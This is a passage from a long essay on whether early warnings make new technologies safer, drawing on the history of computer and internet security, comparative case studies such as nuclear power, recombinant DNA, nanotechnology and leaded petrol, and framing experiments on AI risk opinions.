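He was addressing his profession in public, and some of its members were already taking precautions. The designers of Multics, a shared system at MIT, explained at the same conference how to keep audit records that one or two people would find hard to destroy unnoticed (*A brief description of privacy measures in the Multics operating system*, 1967).

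The next warning went to the government in secret. The Department of Defense wanted to handle classified documents on shared computers, and in 1967 its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) formed a task force under Ware. Its findings appeared as the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970). The members thought existing technology could protect a closed system, in which cleared staff worked at guarded terminals, but not an open one, with uncleared users on unprotected lines. They advised against keeping classified information on open systems unless its owner could accept a significant risk of accidental disclosure. They also wanted to persuade designers to install controls "before the fact".

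The task force asked for its report to go to industry and research groups, because industry would eventually have to supply the safeguards. But the report was marked Confidential, even though a note at the front said it contained nothing that wasn't available in a good technical library. It was classified for fear that readers would take it for official policy. Ware wrote in the foreword to a 1979 reissue that the report had gone mostly to defence agencies and their contractors, and that civil agencies and industry generally never saw it. ARPA declassified it only in October 1975.

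James Anderson, a consultant who had sat on the task force's technical panel, wrote the third warning for the Air Force. Anderson (1972) reported in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that manufacturers had designed their systems for a "benign environment", in which any breach of the rules must be an accident. They dismissed deliberate attack as unrealistic for the commercial customers who bought most of their machines. Teams that tried to break into these systems had always succeeded, and Anderson noted that even a failed attempt would not show that a system was secure. He saw little chance of making a system safe "by retrofit" unless its designers had planned for security from the beginning. He wrote for a government audience, but this time anyone who knew to ask for the study could get it.

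Anderson thought the 1970 report had missed its mark and might even have done harm, because its criteria were necessary but not sufficient for security. Ware (2000), announcing an online edition, claimed that the report had launched computer security inside the Defense Department and eventually elsewhere. Both may be right, since they were writing 28 years apart. Ware's *Perspectives on Trusted Computer Systems* (1988), presented at an Australian conference, traces the later history, including the 1983 "Orange Book", a set of government standards for evaluating secure systems.

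Bob Metcalfe's warning was the shortest and went to the people best placed to act on it. In December 1973 he sent a memo, *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care* (Metcalfe, 1973), to the sites on the ARPANET, the ARPA-funded network of research computers from which the internet grew. He complained that people chose passwords such as their first names or their computer's name spelled backwards, and that strangers could dial into the network without identifying themselves. Intruders had recently crashed at least two major computers, and two high-school students in Los Angeles had obtained the most powerful password on a third. His readers, like any colleagues warned privately, could have changed their procedures the next morning.

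None of the four warnings was addressed to the general public, and the same few people kept giving and receiving them. Edward Glaser, for instance, chaired both the technical panel for the 1970 report and the panel behind Anderson's study.

### Why the network had so little protection

The warnings came before Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn published the details of TCP/IP in 1974. TCP/IP is the set of rules by which separate networks exchange data.

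The familiar explanation for the early internet's weak security is that its builders trusted one another. One of them recalled in Xconomy's *What ARPANET’s History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019) that they thought they were building a prototype, and that whoever built the next network would learn from their mistakes. David Clark, an MIT computer scientist who led much of the internet's design in the 1980s, said they knew untrustworthy people existed, "and we thought we could exclude them" (quoted in Bibliobytes' *Internet of Crime?* (2015)). The historian Bradley Fidler, whom Xconomy also interviewed, thinks trust is only part of the explanation.

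In *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, Clark (1988) listed the designers' seven goals in order of importance. The network had to keep working when parts of it failed, carry several types of service, and accept many kinds of network. Shared management, cost and ease of connection came next. Accountability, meaning a record of who used which resources, came last, and Clark admitted that it had received very little attention. He explained that in wartime an army cares less about accounting than about using whatever is available. He thought the designers of a commercial network would have put the goals in nearly the opposite order.

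When Clark annotated his paper in 2013, he found it odd that he had never used the word "security" in it. He had written about surviving failures without suggesting that somebody might cause them on purpose. Around 2008, he had put security first in a list of goals for a new internet.

Encryption would have been demanding for the computers of the 1970s. Clark recalls that designers rejected variable-length addresses, which would have lasted better, because routers (the machines that pass messages on) could not read them fast enough. Encrypting a message takes far more computation than reading its address, although the computers at each end could have done the encrypting instead of the routers. Two computers also needed to share a secret key before they could communicate privately, until academics published a way to avoid this in 1976.

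The US government made encryption even harder to use. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that strong codes would spread abroad. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) reports that the agency tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding research on codes, and that an engineering society was warned its symposium would break arms export rules. The government treated encryption products as munitions for about two decades, so companies built weak "export-grade" versions into their standards. In 2023, security researchers were still finding serious flaws caused by this policy in a radio system that police and other emergency services use. The NSA's fear was also a kind of early warning, but the restrictions it led to made communications less secure.

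Ware's prediction about money also held up. In 1998 seven members of L0pht, a group of hackers, told a Senate panel that computer companies did not care about security and had no reason to, because failure cost them nothing (The Washington Post, 2015). According to the Lowy Institute, their main point was that companies gained by releasing products as fast as possible, whether or not they were secure. Licences generally disclaimed responsibility for losses, so these companies bore even less of the loss than the developer in the invented example, who bore a fifth.

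### Retrofitting the internet's directory

The domain name system, which Paul Mockapetris designed in 1983, translates the names people use into the numbers computers use to find each other. When you type in your bank's name, your computer requests the bank's number from a nearby server called a resolver. The resolver forwards the request, with a tag between 0 and 65,535, to the server responsible for that name. It accepts the first reply that carries the right tag and saves the answer for the next person who requests it.

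A forger can therefore send the resolver a stream of false replies with guessed tags. If one with the right tag arrives before the real reply, the resolver sends all its users to the forger's machine. The researcher Steven Bellovin worked out in 1990 how to break into computers with false answers from the name system, and he withheld his paper until 1995. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a way to guess again and again without waiting. Software makers worked together in secret and released a fix within months. It required the forger to guess a second number as well, which made forgery much harder but still possible.

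DNSSEC, the proper remedy for forged answers in the domain name system (DNS), has the owner of each name attach a digital signature that a resolver can check. Engineers published the first standard in 1997, found that it would not work on a large network, and rewrote it by 2005. The operators of the DNS root signed it in 2010. In the mid-2020s, fewer than one in ten .com names had signatures.

Adoption of DNSSEC, which adds signatures to domain name records, has been slow because owners gain little from signing until resolvers check signatures, and resolvers gain little from checking until owners sign. If a tenth of owners sign, and a third of people use resolvers that check, then about one lookup in thirty is protected, assuming the two are unrelated. Signing also carries a risk that doing nothing does not, because a mistake with the signature can knock the owner's website offline. In 2017,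 the engineers in charge postponed replacing the system's master key for about a year because they feared that some resolvers would stop working.

Web encryption was retrofitted faster. Ordinary web pages used to travel unencrypted, so anyone on the route could read or alter them. From about 2015 a non-profit gave websites free certificates, which they need for encryption, and in 2018 Google's Chrome browser began labelling unencrypted sites "not secure". By the early 2020s more than nine in ten pages opened in Chrome were encrypted. A few browser makers could embarrass the owners of millions of websites in front of their visitors, but nobody has comparable power over the owners of domain names.

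### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. He seems not to have intended damage, but the program infected the same machines repeatedly until they could do nothing else. The usual estimate is that it infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those on the internet, though nobody counted them. Clark was chairing a meeting of network engineers when the news arrived. *A Flaw In The Design* (Timberg, 2015) describes this as the moment he grasped the internet's dark side.

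The program used weaknesses that people had already described. It guessed passwords by trying, for example, the user's first name or the account name spelled backwards. Metcalfe had complained about similar password habits 15 years earlier. It also used a *buffer overflow*, in which a program does not check the length of incoming text, and text too long for the memory set aside for it spills into the memory next to it. An attacker can write the excess text so that the computer runs it as instructions. The second volume of Anderson's study had described this type of flaw in 1972.

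Within weeks, ARPA, by then called DARPA, paid Carnegie Mellon University to set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), which collected reports of attacks and flaws and passed on advice. Nuclear operators had likewise set up a safety institute within months of the Three Mile Island accident, after years of warnings. CERT could only advise, whereas the nuclear institute could report a company to the company's own board.

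Nobody redesigned the network, and Clark writes that by the early 1990s security was an important but unresolved objective. Redesign became harder as the network grew from some 60,000 connected computers in 1988 to more than 100 million by 2001.

### The worms of 2001 to 2003

The worst early worms of the new century attacked software from Microsoft, which had already published a fix in each of these cases.

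| Worm | Fix published | Worm struck |
|---|---|---|
| Code Red | June 2001 | July 2001 |
| Slammer | July 2002 | January 2003 |
| Blaster | July 2003 | August 2003 |

The Code Red and Slammer worms both relied on buffer overflows. Code Red infected more than 350,000 computers in under a day, and Slammer reached most of the world's vulnerable machines in about ten minutes, too fast for anyone to intervene. The victims were customers who had not installed the fix, often because they feared it would break something else or did not know they were running the vulnerable program.

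In September 2001, after the Code Red and Nimda worms, the research company Gartner advised businesses to consider replacing Microsoft's web server. Security failures were beginning to hurt the company. In January 2002 Microsoft's chairman, Bill Gates, wrote to all employees that they should choose fixing security problems over adding features when they could not do both. Microsoft then stopped most work on Windows for some weeks while thousands of engineers took training and searched old code for flaws.

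In 2004 Microsoft made its Security Development Lifecycle, a set of development rules, compulsory. Before writing code, a team has to list who might attack the product and how. Engineers check the code with automatic tools and avoid functions known to be dangerous, and a final review can delay the release. Steven Lipner, one of the main architects of the rules, had been a member of the panel for Anderson's 1972 study. His career is direct evidence for the mixed answer, that early discussion does little by itself but supplies people who know what to do once an accident gives them the authority.

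Microsoft later reported that the versions of Windows it wrote under the new rules needed far fewer urgent fixes in their first year than earlier versions. The company was counting its own flaws, and a count can also fall because outsiders search less, though Microsoft was under closer scrutiny than ever. In 2004 it also turned on a firewall by default and pressed customers to accept automatic updates. These changes probably did as much as the development rules to end the run of worms.

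### Quarrels over disclosure

Someone who finds a flaw in a program can report it privately to the maker or publish it. CERT at first kept reports private until the maker had a fix. Researchers complained that this gave makers no reason to fix flaws quickly, and in 1993 some of them started Bugtraq, a mailing list that published flaws in full. Makers objected that the list helped criminals exploit the flaws.

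Both sides of the disclosure debate moved towards fixed deadlines. In 2000 a researcher who called himself Rain Forest Puppy published a policy that gave software makers five days to answer him before he went public. CERT announced the same year that it would normally publish after 45 days, with or without a fix. In October 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, attacked full publication as "information anarchy" and said that researchers' published examples had helped people write worms. His critics replied that the worms also relied on flaws in Microsoft's software.

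The argument over publishing flaws resumed after 2014, when Google formed a team to look for flaws in other companies' products and gave those companies 90 days to fix each one before it was made public. Within months, Google published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft's planned fix, and Microsoft protested that its customers would suffer. Google kept the deadline but added a short grace period for companies with a fix almost ready.

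People who find software flaws now usually follow a process that its supporters call coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately, the maker gets a limited time to fix the flaw, and then both publish. The International Organization for Standardization issued a standard for this process in 2014, and in 2020 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to publish instructions for people who want to report flaws. Coordinated disclosure is a clear safety norm, and most researchers follow it though no law requires them to. Economists have measured how much the threat of publication speeds up fixes.

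This norm emerged long after the software was in wide use. It came from about twenty years of public argument between people who depended on each other, not from a single disaster. Researchers had leverage that Ware and Anderson had lacked, because they could embarrass a company in front of its customers.

### Secure by design

Governments have returned to Anderson's advice half a century later. In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies abroad called on companies to make software *secure by design*. They said software makers should take responsibility for their customers' security and prevent whole classes of flaw, so that customers do not have to keep installing fixes. In May 2024, 68 companies signed a voluntary pledge to show progress within a year on goals such as ending default passwords.

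The American policy has since weakened. Two officials who had led the campaign resigned in April 2025, and in June President Trump dropped his predecessor's plan to make federal suppliers submit proof that they develop software securely.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to meet two sets of obligations. From September 2026 they must report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and from December 2027 they must meet design requirements. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. A separate directive requires member states to make producers liable for harm from defective software from December 2026. In the invented example, these laws raise the developer's share of the loss. It is too early to know whether they will change practice.

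Many security problems remain. Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches found that organisations had completely fixed only about 54% of the flaws attackers were exploiting in their internet-facing devices over the year, and that the median fix took 32 days. Researchers recorded about 40,000 new flaws in 2024, compared with fewer than 7,000 in 2016, partly because more people were looking. The type of flaw is better evidence of how little has changed. Microsoft said in 2019 that about 70% of the flaws it fixed each year were memory-handling errors, which include buffer overflows. Newer programming languages prevent most of these errors automatically, but companies still depend on enormous amounts of code written in older ones.

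### Too late, or the wrong people?

Ware, Anderson and Metcalfe described tapped lines, malicious users and guessable passwords before Cerf and Kahn published their design for the internet. These dates only partly support Vermeer's view of the internet as a case of the dilemma of control, in which nobody could see the risks while the design was easy to change. Nobody foresaw that billions of strangers would use a network built for a few research sites. Some late repairs did work, including web encryption and the improvements to Windows, although they took decades and cost far more than early work would have.

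The other interpretation is that the warnings went to the wrong people. The 1970 report supports this because it was secret, so the computer industry could not read advice meant partly for its own designers. Anderson's study was public, but a manufacturer that sold mostly to businesses had little reason to read a plan for the Air Force.

However, the warning did reach some people who could act on it. Lawrence Roberts, who led the ARPANET project, sat on Ware's task force, and ARPA both commissioned the security report and paid for the network. ARPA could have made careful practice a condition of joining, much as the National Institutes of Health did for recombinant DNA. It may not have done so because the task force had defined the problem as protecting classified documents and had advised keeping them off open systems. Someone building an open network for researchers could follow this advice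 simply by keeping secrets off the network.

Metcalfe's memo is harder to fit to this reading. He described the weak passwords to the people who ran the computers, and 15 years later the Morris worm was guessing passwords of the same kind. His readers lost little when someone broke in, and many of the people running computers in 1988 had never read the memo. The same was true of the software companies that multiplied in the 1980s and 1990s. As the theory of imprinting would predict, they took up the concerns of their own time, which were speed and new features.

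## Comparisons across many technologies

So much else was happening in computing and nuclear power that nobody can isolate the effect of the early warnings in either field. Comparing many technologies could help, because a factor that matters should usually be present in the successes and missing from the failures. But the result can depend heavily on which cases researchers choose.

### A search for self-governance

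For *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021), Loke looked for cases in which scientists or firms had restrained a technology themselves. Loke found 20 candidates through internet searches, the scholarly literature and colleagues, spent one to two hours on each, and rated it high, moderate or low on three criteria: whether private actors led the effort, whether they were trying to prevent harm to outsiders, and whether the effort concerned a technology. The criteria measure how closely a case resembles the development of AI, Loke's main interest, not whether the self-governance succeeded. Seven cases stood out, but Loke dropped one, an American aviation law, for lack of information.

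The remaining six were Szilard's campaign, the Asilomar conference of 1975, and later efforts by biology journals, synthetic biologists, makers of synthetic DNA and people working on nanotechnology. Loke thought five factors made such efforts more likely. Recent events had made the danger seem real, as the approach of war did in 1939 and the anthrax letters did in 2001. Governments seemed ready to step in if nobody else acted, though not in Szilard's case. The field was small, as in synthetic DNA, where four companies controlled 80% of the market. Gatekeepers such as journals or large customers supported the effort, and so did at least a few eminent scientists.

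According to Loke, the most successful efforts had all or nearly all of these factors. Even if each factor is either present or absent, five factors can combine in 32 ways, so six cases cannot show which ones matter. Loke warned that four of the six cases came from biology. The search was also for distinct episodes, so it would probably have missed a norm that grew slowly, such as the coordinated disclosure of software flaws.

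Loke concluded that abstract arguments about distant dangers are unlikely to prompt self-governance alone. People worried about the long-term risks of AI might therefore connect them to present problems such as data privacy, and prepare to make use of alarming events. In an online discussion of the study, a reader replied that the cases show only that a danger has to seem real and prominent, with little evidence of how to make it seem that way, so talking about the extreme danger itself might also work. The reader added that nuclear weapons and engineered germs are violent and dramatic, so the cases may even count against starting with milder hazards. The reply is sound. Prominence can also result from early discussion, since Berg's laboratory was ready to go ahead with its virus experiment until Pollack telephoned. A researcher who assumes a danger was already prominent may miss the effect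 of the discussion.

Loke named Szilard's campaign and Asilomar as the two most successful cases. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that Grace, who studied Szilard in far more detail, found that he had at best limited or ambiguous success. Loke and Grace largely agree about what happened but measure success differently. Loke counts the papers that physicists and journals withheld, while Grace also asks whether withholding them changed the race for the bomb. Asilomar's success also depends on the measure, because scientists followed its rules but the rules were never tested against a dangerous organism. Comparisons that count cooperation as success will therefore find more successes than those that count avoided harm.

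### Famous precedents

Vermeer chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in the ways these technologies had been governed, and because the four differ. He concluded that governance works when the people involved agree on norms and keep agreeing on them.

His best evidence comes from changes within a single technology. After clumsy attempts to restrict research on codes, the National Security Agency began talking openly to academics in 1979, and the two sides agreed on when the agency could legitimately review the academics' work. Over the next two decades banks, shops and hospitals came to need strong encryption, companies felt shut out of the decisions, and the agreement broke down. Congress and the courts then weakened the export controls, which the government largely dismantled. Genetic engineering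 changed in a similar way. A small group settled a narrow technical question in 1975, while the later debate about editing human embryos involved ethics, more money and many more people.

In both cases, though, agreement broke down as the number of people with a stake grew. Consensus may therefore result from a field being small and having little money in it, in which case urging people to agree would not help much.

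Vermeer's classification of the internet shows how much these comparisons depend on one person's judgement. His table of characteristics has a "no" for the internet under security or safety risks, although he writes elsewhere that its early developers worried about privacy and information security almost from the start. A researcher who gave more weight to Ware's warnings would have entered a "yes" and treated the internet as a case where designers knew about the risks but left them for later.

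Hatz reviewed how scholars use nuclear history to think about AI. She searched academic databases, preprints and the web for works in English that drew explicit lessons, and kept 43. She left out works that made no recommendations about AI, so her sample probably omits scholars who decided that nuclear history had nothing to teach. The 43 works also all rely on the same history. Hatz reports that scholars themselves raise the problems of having only a single case and no counterfactual.

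Between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously considered handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body, a proposal that would normally have seemed naive. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study Hatz summarises, attribute this to the bomb's spectacular impact and the sense of crisis. The physicist Niels Bohr had appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt before anyone used the bomb. This fits the mixed answer, in which early discussion prepares ideas and a shock leads people to consider them. The plan failed, partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance.

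### Warnings that people ignored

The largest collection of cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), which covers 14 hazards, including asbestos, radiation and overfishing. For each one, the editors asked experts to date the first credible scientific warning, describe what the authorities did about it, and set out the costs and benefits. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the editors also asked them to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times" and not by hindsight.

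The delays were long. Doctors reported the first radiation injuries in 1896, and a clear warning about asbestos came in 1898, about a century before Britain banned the last type in common use. The agency's director wrote in the preface that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information. This matches the result of the invented example when the people who profit bear only a fifth of the loss.

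Most of these warnings came when people were already using the products and some were already ill, so they were not early discussion. They are better evidence on whether safety follows harm, and they count against the simplest form of that view. Asbestos killed people slowly and separately, often decades after they had breathed it in, and no single event like Three Mile Island forced companies and regulators to respond.

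The second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* of 2013, contains a case that comes closer to early public discussion. In 1924 several American refinery workers died while making a lead additive for petrol that had just gone on sale. At a one-day public hearing the next year, many experts warned that leaded petrol would damage people's health. An equally effective alcohol additive was available, and experts thought it was cleaner. Companies still sold leaded petrol around the world, and countries began to phase it out only in the 1970s. The deaths and warnings were not enough to stop sales while, for several decades, almost all the research came from the industry that profited or from scientists it paid.

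### How many warnings were false?

The warnings in the 2001 volume had all proved right, so readers cannot tell from it how often warnings are right. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *More late lessons from early warnings* describes it as a study of technologies whose introduction had been followed by unwelcome consequences. The 2001 editors had asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but found none they thought suitable.

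The second volume tried to fill this gap. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner compiled 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation, using a literature search and interviews with experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and scientists were later at least 67% confident that the risk did not exist.

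Only four of the 88 met this test. About a third of the hazards were real, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain or disputed. In most of the others, regulators had never acted, critics had looked at only one of several hazards, or the precaution had created a risk of its own.

The four false positives were all American. In 1971 officials had farmers plant extra maize because they feared a crop disease that did not return. Regulators required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin in 1977, and were reluctant to allow food irradiation, which kills germs. The most expensive mistake began in 1976, when one soldier died in a flu outbreak at an army base. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. The government set aside $135 million and vaccinated about 40 million people, but the epidemic never came,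 and the vaccinations caused some deaths.

One adviser had proposed making the flu vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger. Collingridge recommended this kind of correctable decision. Other advisers apparently rejected the proposal because distributing the vaccine during an outbreak would have taken too long, and they would have been right if the flu had spread quickly.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false positives is misplaced. Their review shows that critics of regulation often cite weak examples, but it is less useful for estimating how often warnings are wrong, because most of its 88 cases came from a few books and articles by authors who wanted to show that regulators overreact. Nobody knows how many other warnings those authors passed over. A ban also removes much of the reason to study a substance, so evidence that it is safe may never appear.

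The definition of a false positive also leaves out warnings that did harm without any regulation. In 1998 a small study suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Larger studies found no link and health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner classed this as an unregulated alarm. But fewer British parents had their children vaccinated, so the false alarm still did harm. The scientists' moratorium of 1974 could not be a false positive under this definition either, because no regulator imposed it.

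### Technologies that people held back

AI Impacts, the research group Grace founded, chose its cases in the opposite way, looking for valuable technologies that people could have developed faster but did not. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws on three studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger and warns that he is less confident than his wording suggests.

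Geoengineering, or deliberate intervention in the climate, is the best example of restraint that did not follow an accident. Spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere might cool the planet for $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and Korzekwa puts the benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion. Climate scientists and campaigners prevented most research on it. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, an eminent atmospheric chemist, published a paper on the idea, and within two years the number of papers had increased more than twentyfold. The field was small enough that one respected person could do a great deal to end the taboo.

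This restraint also limited the evidence on safety. Opponents argued against experiments because nobody had shown them to be safe, but they had prevented even the small experiments that could have provided evidence. Early warnings can therefore backfire by creating a norm against a technology that stops research into how dangerous it is. This is a more specific problem than those described in the theories of timing.

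People who study precaution disagree about the second case, nuclear power. Korzekwa says that safety oversight raised the cost of building American plants tenfold and slowed the learning that would have made them cheaper and safer. Hansen and Tickner emphasise slow growth in demand for electricity and the high cost of borrowing caused by inflation. By September 1974, more than four years before Three Mile Island, utilities had delayed 57 of 191 planned reactors, and by November 1975 they had delayed 122 and cancelled nine. The two accounts are compatible, since regulation was one reason the plants cost so much to build.

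The third case is the *human challenge trial*, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. Korzekwa thinks such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but researchers ran the first for covid only after regulators had approved several vaccines. The caution came from past abuses. In 1972 the press revealed that American health officials had left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for decades in a study at Tuskegee, Alabama. A 1974 law led to ethics boards for federally funded research on people, which were still enforcing that norm of caution half a century later.

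Korzekwa's biggest doubt is whether anyone was strongly tempted in these cases. Cooling the planet or developing a vaccine faster would benefit everybody, but it is unclear how much any one company would have gained, and the cases are poor evidence about technologies that make their developers rich.

AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists events that activists used to argue for new policies. Three Mile Island and several others drew responses out of proportion to the harm. Covid killed millions and may have come from a laboratory, but led to no significant change in policy on risky virus research. Mad cow disease also killed people and had nothing to do with genetic engineering, but opposition to genetically modified food rose sharply in many European countries after it, between 1996 and 1999, and countries stopped approving the crops. The list also gives the cloning of Dolly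 the sheep in 1997 as a cause of this opposition, and the two events were too close together to separate their effects. Heninger cautioned that he had not checked every example thoroughly.

### Nanotechnology: early, public and paid for

Nanotechnology is the closest thing to a test of early discussion alone. People debated its dangers in public before there were many products, governments paid for research on the risks, and no disaster interrupted the debate.

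Nanotechnology covers materials and devices measured in nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described machines that would build things molecule by molecule. Some would copy themselves, and he warned that if these escaped they might consume all living things, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". Drexler helped to found the Foresight Institute to prepare society for the technology. Its guidelines, which followed a workshop in 1999, advised developers not to build self-copying machines that could survive outside controlled conditions. Brenner had wanted weakened bacteria in 1975 for much the same reason.

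Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the danger to a much larger audience. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in Wired magazine in April 2000, he argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were uniquely dangerous because their products might copy themselves. He proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research. The essay was awkward for officials because President Clinton had announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates federal spending in the field, less than three months earlier.

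Many chemists tried to separate their work from Drexler's. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that Drexler's machines were chemically impossible, and in 2003 accused him of frightening children. Drexler's warning had made mainstream scientists defensive about the hazard he cared about, but had made it easier for them to discuss a more ordinary one, the possibility that tiny particles are poisonous.

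The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2013) says that the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003 set up programmes on environmental, health and safety concerns, among other things. Congress therefore addressed safety in the law that authorised the research, which it had not done for computer networks.

After campaigners had called for a moratorium and newspapers had reported that Prince Charles was worried, the British government commissioned a study of nanotechnology from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. Their 2004 report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, concluded that most of the field posed no new risks and that a moratorium was unjustified. It dismissed grey goo as a distraction, but recommended that regulators treat loose manufactured nanoparticles as new chemicals and that companies avoid releasing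 them. It also recommended a research centre costing £5 million to £6 million a year. The government did not fund the centre, and in 2007 its own science advisers complained that it had spent only about £600,000 a year on research into health and environmental effects.

The United States spent more, but safety remained a small part of the budget. EHS Today's *Official* reports the National Research Council's finding that 3.7% of the initiative's 2006 budget went to environmental, health and safety research. Even that figure was too high. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found that 22 of 119 projects that agencies had counted as safety research in 2006 were about something else, often the use of nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards.

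The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Funding* page, from around 2009, listed almost $12 billion for the whole programme and over $350 million for safety research. Its *NNI Budget* page, from about three years later, listed almost $18 billion and nearly $650 million. Safety research therefore accounted for a little under $300 million, or about 5%, of the roughly $6 billion added between the two totals. This estimate is rough because the figures are rounded and include budget requests, but it suggests that safety's share rose modestly after people criticised it.

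The money did pay for useful work. According to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Fact Sheet* (2010), American researchers published 277 papers on nanotechnology safety in 2008, compared with 243 from the European Union and 63 from China. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health promoted worker training and visited companies to help them manage risks. In 2013 it recommended an exposure limit for workers handling carbon nanotubes, tiny, very strong tubes of carbon atoms. Nobody seems to have measured how much laboratories and factories changed their habits as a result.

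Voluntary reporting of nanomaterials failed in both Britain and the United States. In September 2006 the British government asked companies and researchers to report the nanomaterials they were making, and it received 13 submissions in two years. The US Environmental Protection Agency began a similar scheme in 2008. In its first year 29 companies reported on 123 materials, and the agency estimated that about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale were missing. Only four companies agreed to help develop new safety data. The European Commission's 2008 code of conduct for researchers was also voluntary.

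France made reporting compulsory from 2013, and the United States required a one-time report in 2017. Congress was slower to revise its own law. In 2008 the House of Representatives passed amendments by 407 votes to 6, but the Senate did not act on them. Further bills also failed, according to a later edition of a Congressional Research Service report.

Loke attributes the failure of self-governance in nanotechnology to the lack of an obvious danger. Companies also had little to gain from reporting. A firm that reported gave officials information about its products and might attract closer attention, while competitors that stayed silent faced no penalty. No journal, funder or large customer insisted on reporting. By contrast, makers of synthetic DNA had faced pressure from large pharmaceutical customers, and the biologists of the 1970s had needed money from the National Institutes of Health.

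The claim that nanotechnology has had no accident needs qualifying. In 2006 about 100 Germans fell ill after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, but tests found no nanoparticles in it. In 2009 Chinese doctors blamed nanoparticles for severe lung disease in seven female factory workers, two of whom died. Other scientists pointed out that the women had breathed chemical fumes in a room with almost no ventilation. Long carbon nanotubes are a more serious worry, because in 2008 researchers reported that injecting them into mice caused inflammation like that caused by asbestos. Any similar disease in people could take decades to appear, so a clean record to date is weak evidence of safety.

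Early discussion of nanotechnology did not stop the research or obviously turn the public against it. Few people had heard of it, which later made it useful to psychologists studying how opinions form. The discussion produced reports, a law, some research and a recommended exposure limit, but it did not persuade most companies to tell a regulator what they were making.

### The cases side by side

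The table below compares nanotechnology with eight other cases. Most of them are famous, so the proportions in the table can't be generalised to all technologies. People working on recombinant DNA, synthetic DNA and geoengineering changed their conduct without an accident prompting them. In each case, a few scientists, funders or customers could penalise carelessness. Having few companies in an industry was not enough to bring about such a change, because only a handful controlled leaded petrol and they had every reason to keep selling it.

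| Case | Who discussed the danger early | Timing | First serious accident or harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission research | Physicists, in private | 1939, six years before the bomb | None before governments used the bomb | Journals withheld papers; effect on the German project unclear |
| Power reactors | Expert panel and Congress, later protesters | From 1954, before commercial plants | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Safety equipment and a regulator before the accident; better training of operators after it |
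| Recombinant DNA | Biologists, then the public | 1971–75, before commercial use | None | Scientists kept the moratorium and worked more carefully |
| Computer networks | Computer scientists and defence officials | From 1967, before the internet | Morris worm, 1988 | Little protection at first, then decades of retrofitting |
| Synthetic DNA | Manufacturers and large customers | 2009, with the industry established | No known attack | The largest firms screen orders; others need not |
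| Nanotechnology | The public, scientists and governments | From 1986, before most products | None that experts agree on | Safety research and a law; voluntary reporting failed |
| Geoengineering | Climate scientists and campaigners | Before any large-scale use | None | Little research until 2006; opponents blocked experiments |
| Leaded petrol | Health experts, at a public hearing | 1925, soon after sales began | Deaths of refinery workers, 1924 | Wide use for about half a century |
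| Chlorofluorocarbons | Chemists, then the public | 1974, long after wide use began | Ozone hole, reported in 1985 | Treaty to phase them out, 1987 |

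## Experiments on how risk framing changes opinions

Psychologists and political scientists study risk framing by writing several versions of a message about a risk, giving each to a different group of people, and comparing their answers. These experiments supply the counterfactual that case histories lack, since nobody can rerun the history of nuclear power without the warnings. However, they do so only for opinions, and usually only for the few minutes after reading.

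### How a framing experiment works

In a framing experiment, a computer randomly assigns each participant to a group. One group might read that AI could wipe out humanity, another that it discriminates against job applicants, and a control group might read nothing. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups should be similar in age, politics and earlier opinions, so a clear difference between their average answers probably comes from the texts.

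A simpler method is to question the same people before and after they hear a message. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of this kind at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Among the 89 participants, those new to the subject rated the risk higher after the talk, while self-described experts did not. The newcomers may have found the arguments convincing, or they may have wanted to seem open-minded. The survey had no control group to help distinguish these explanations.

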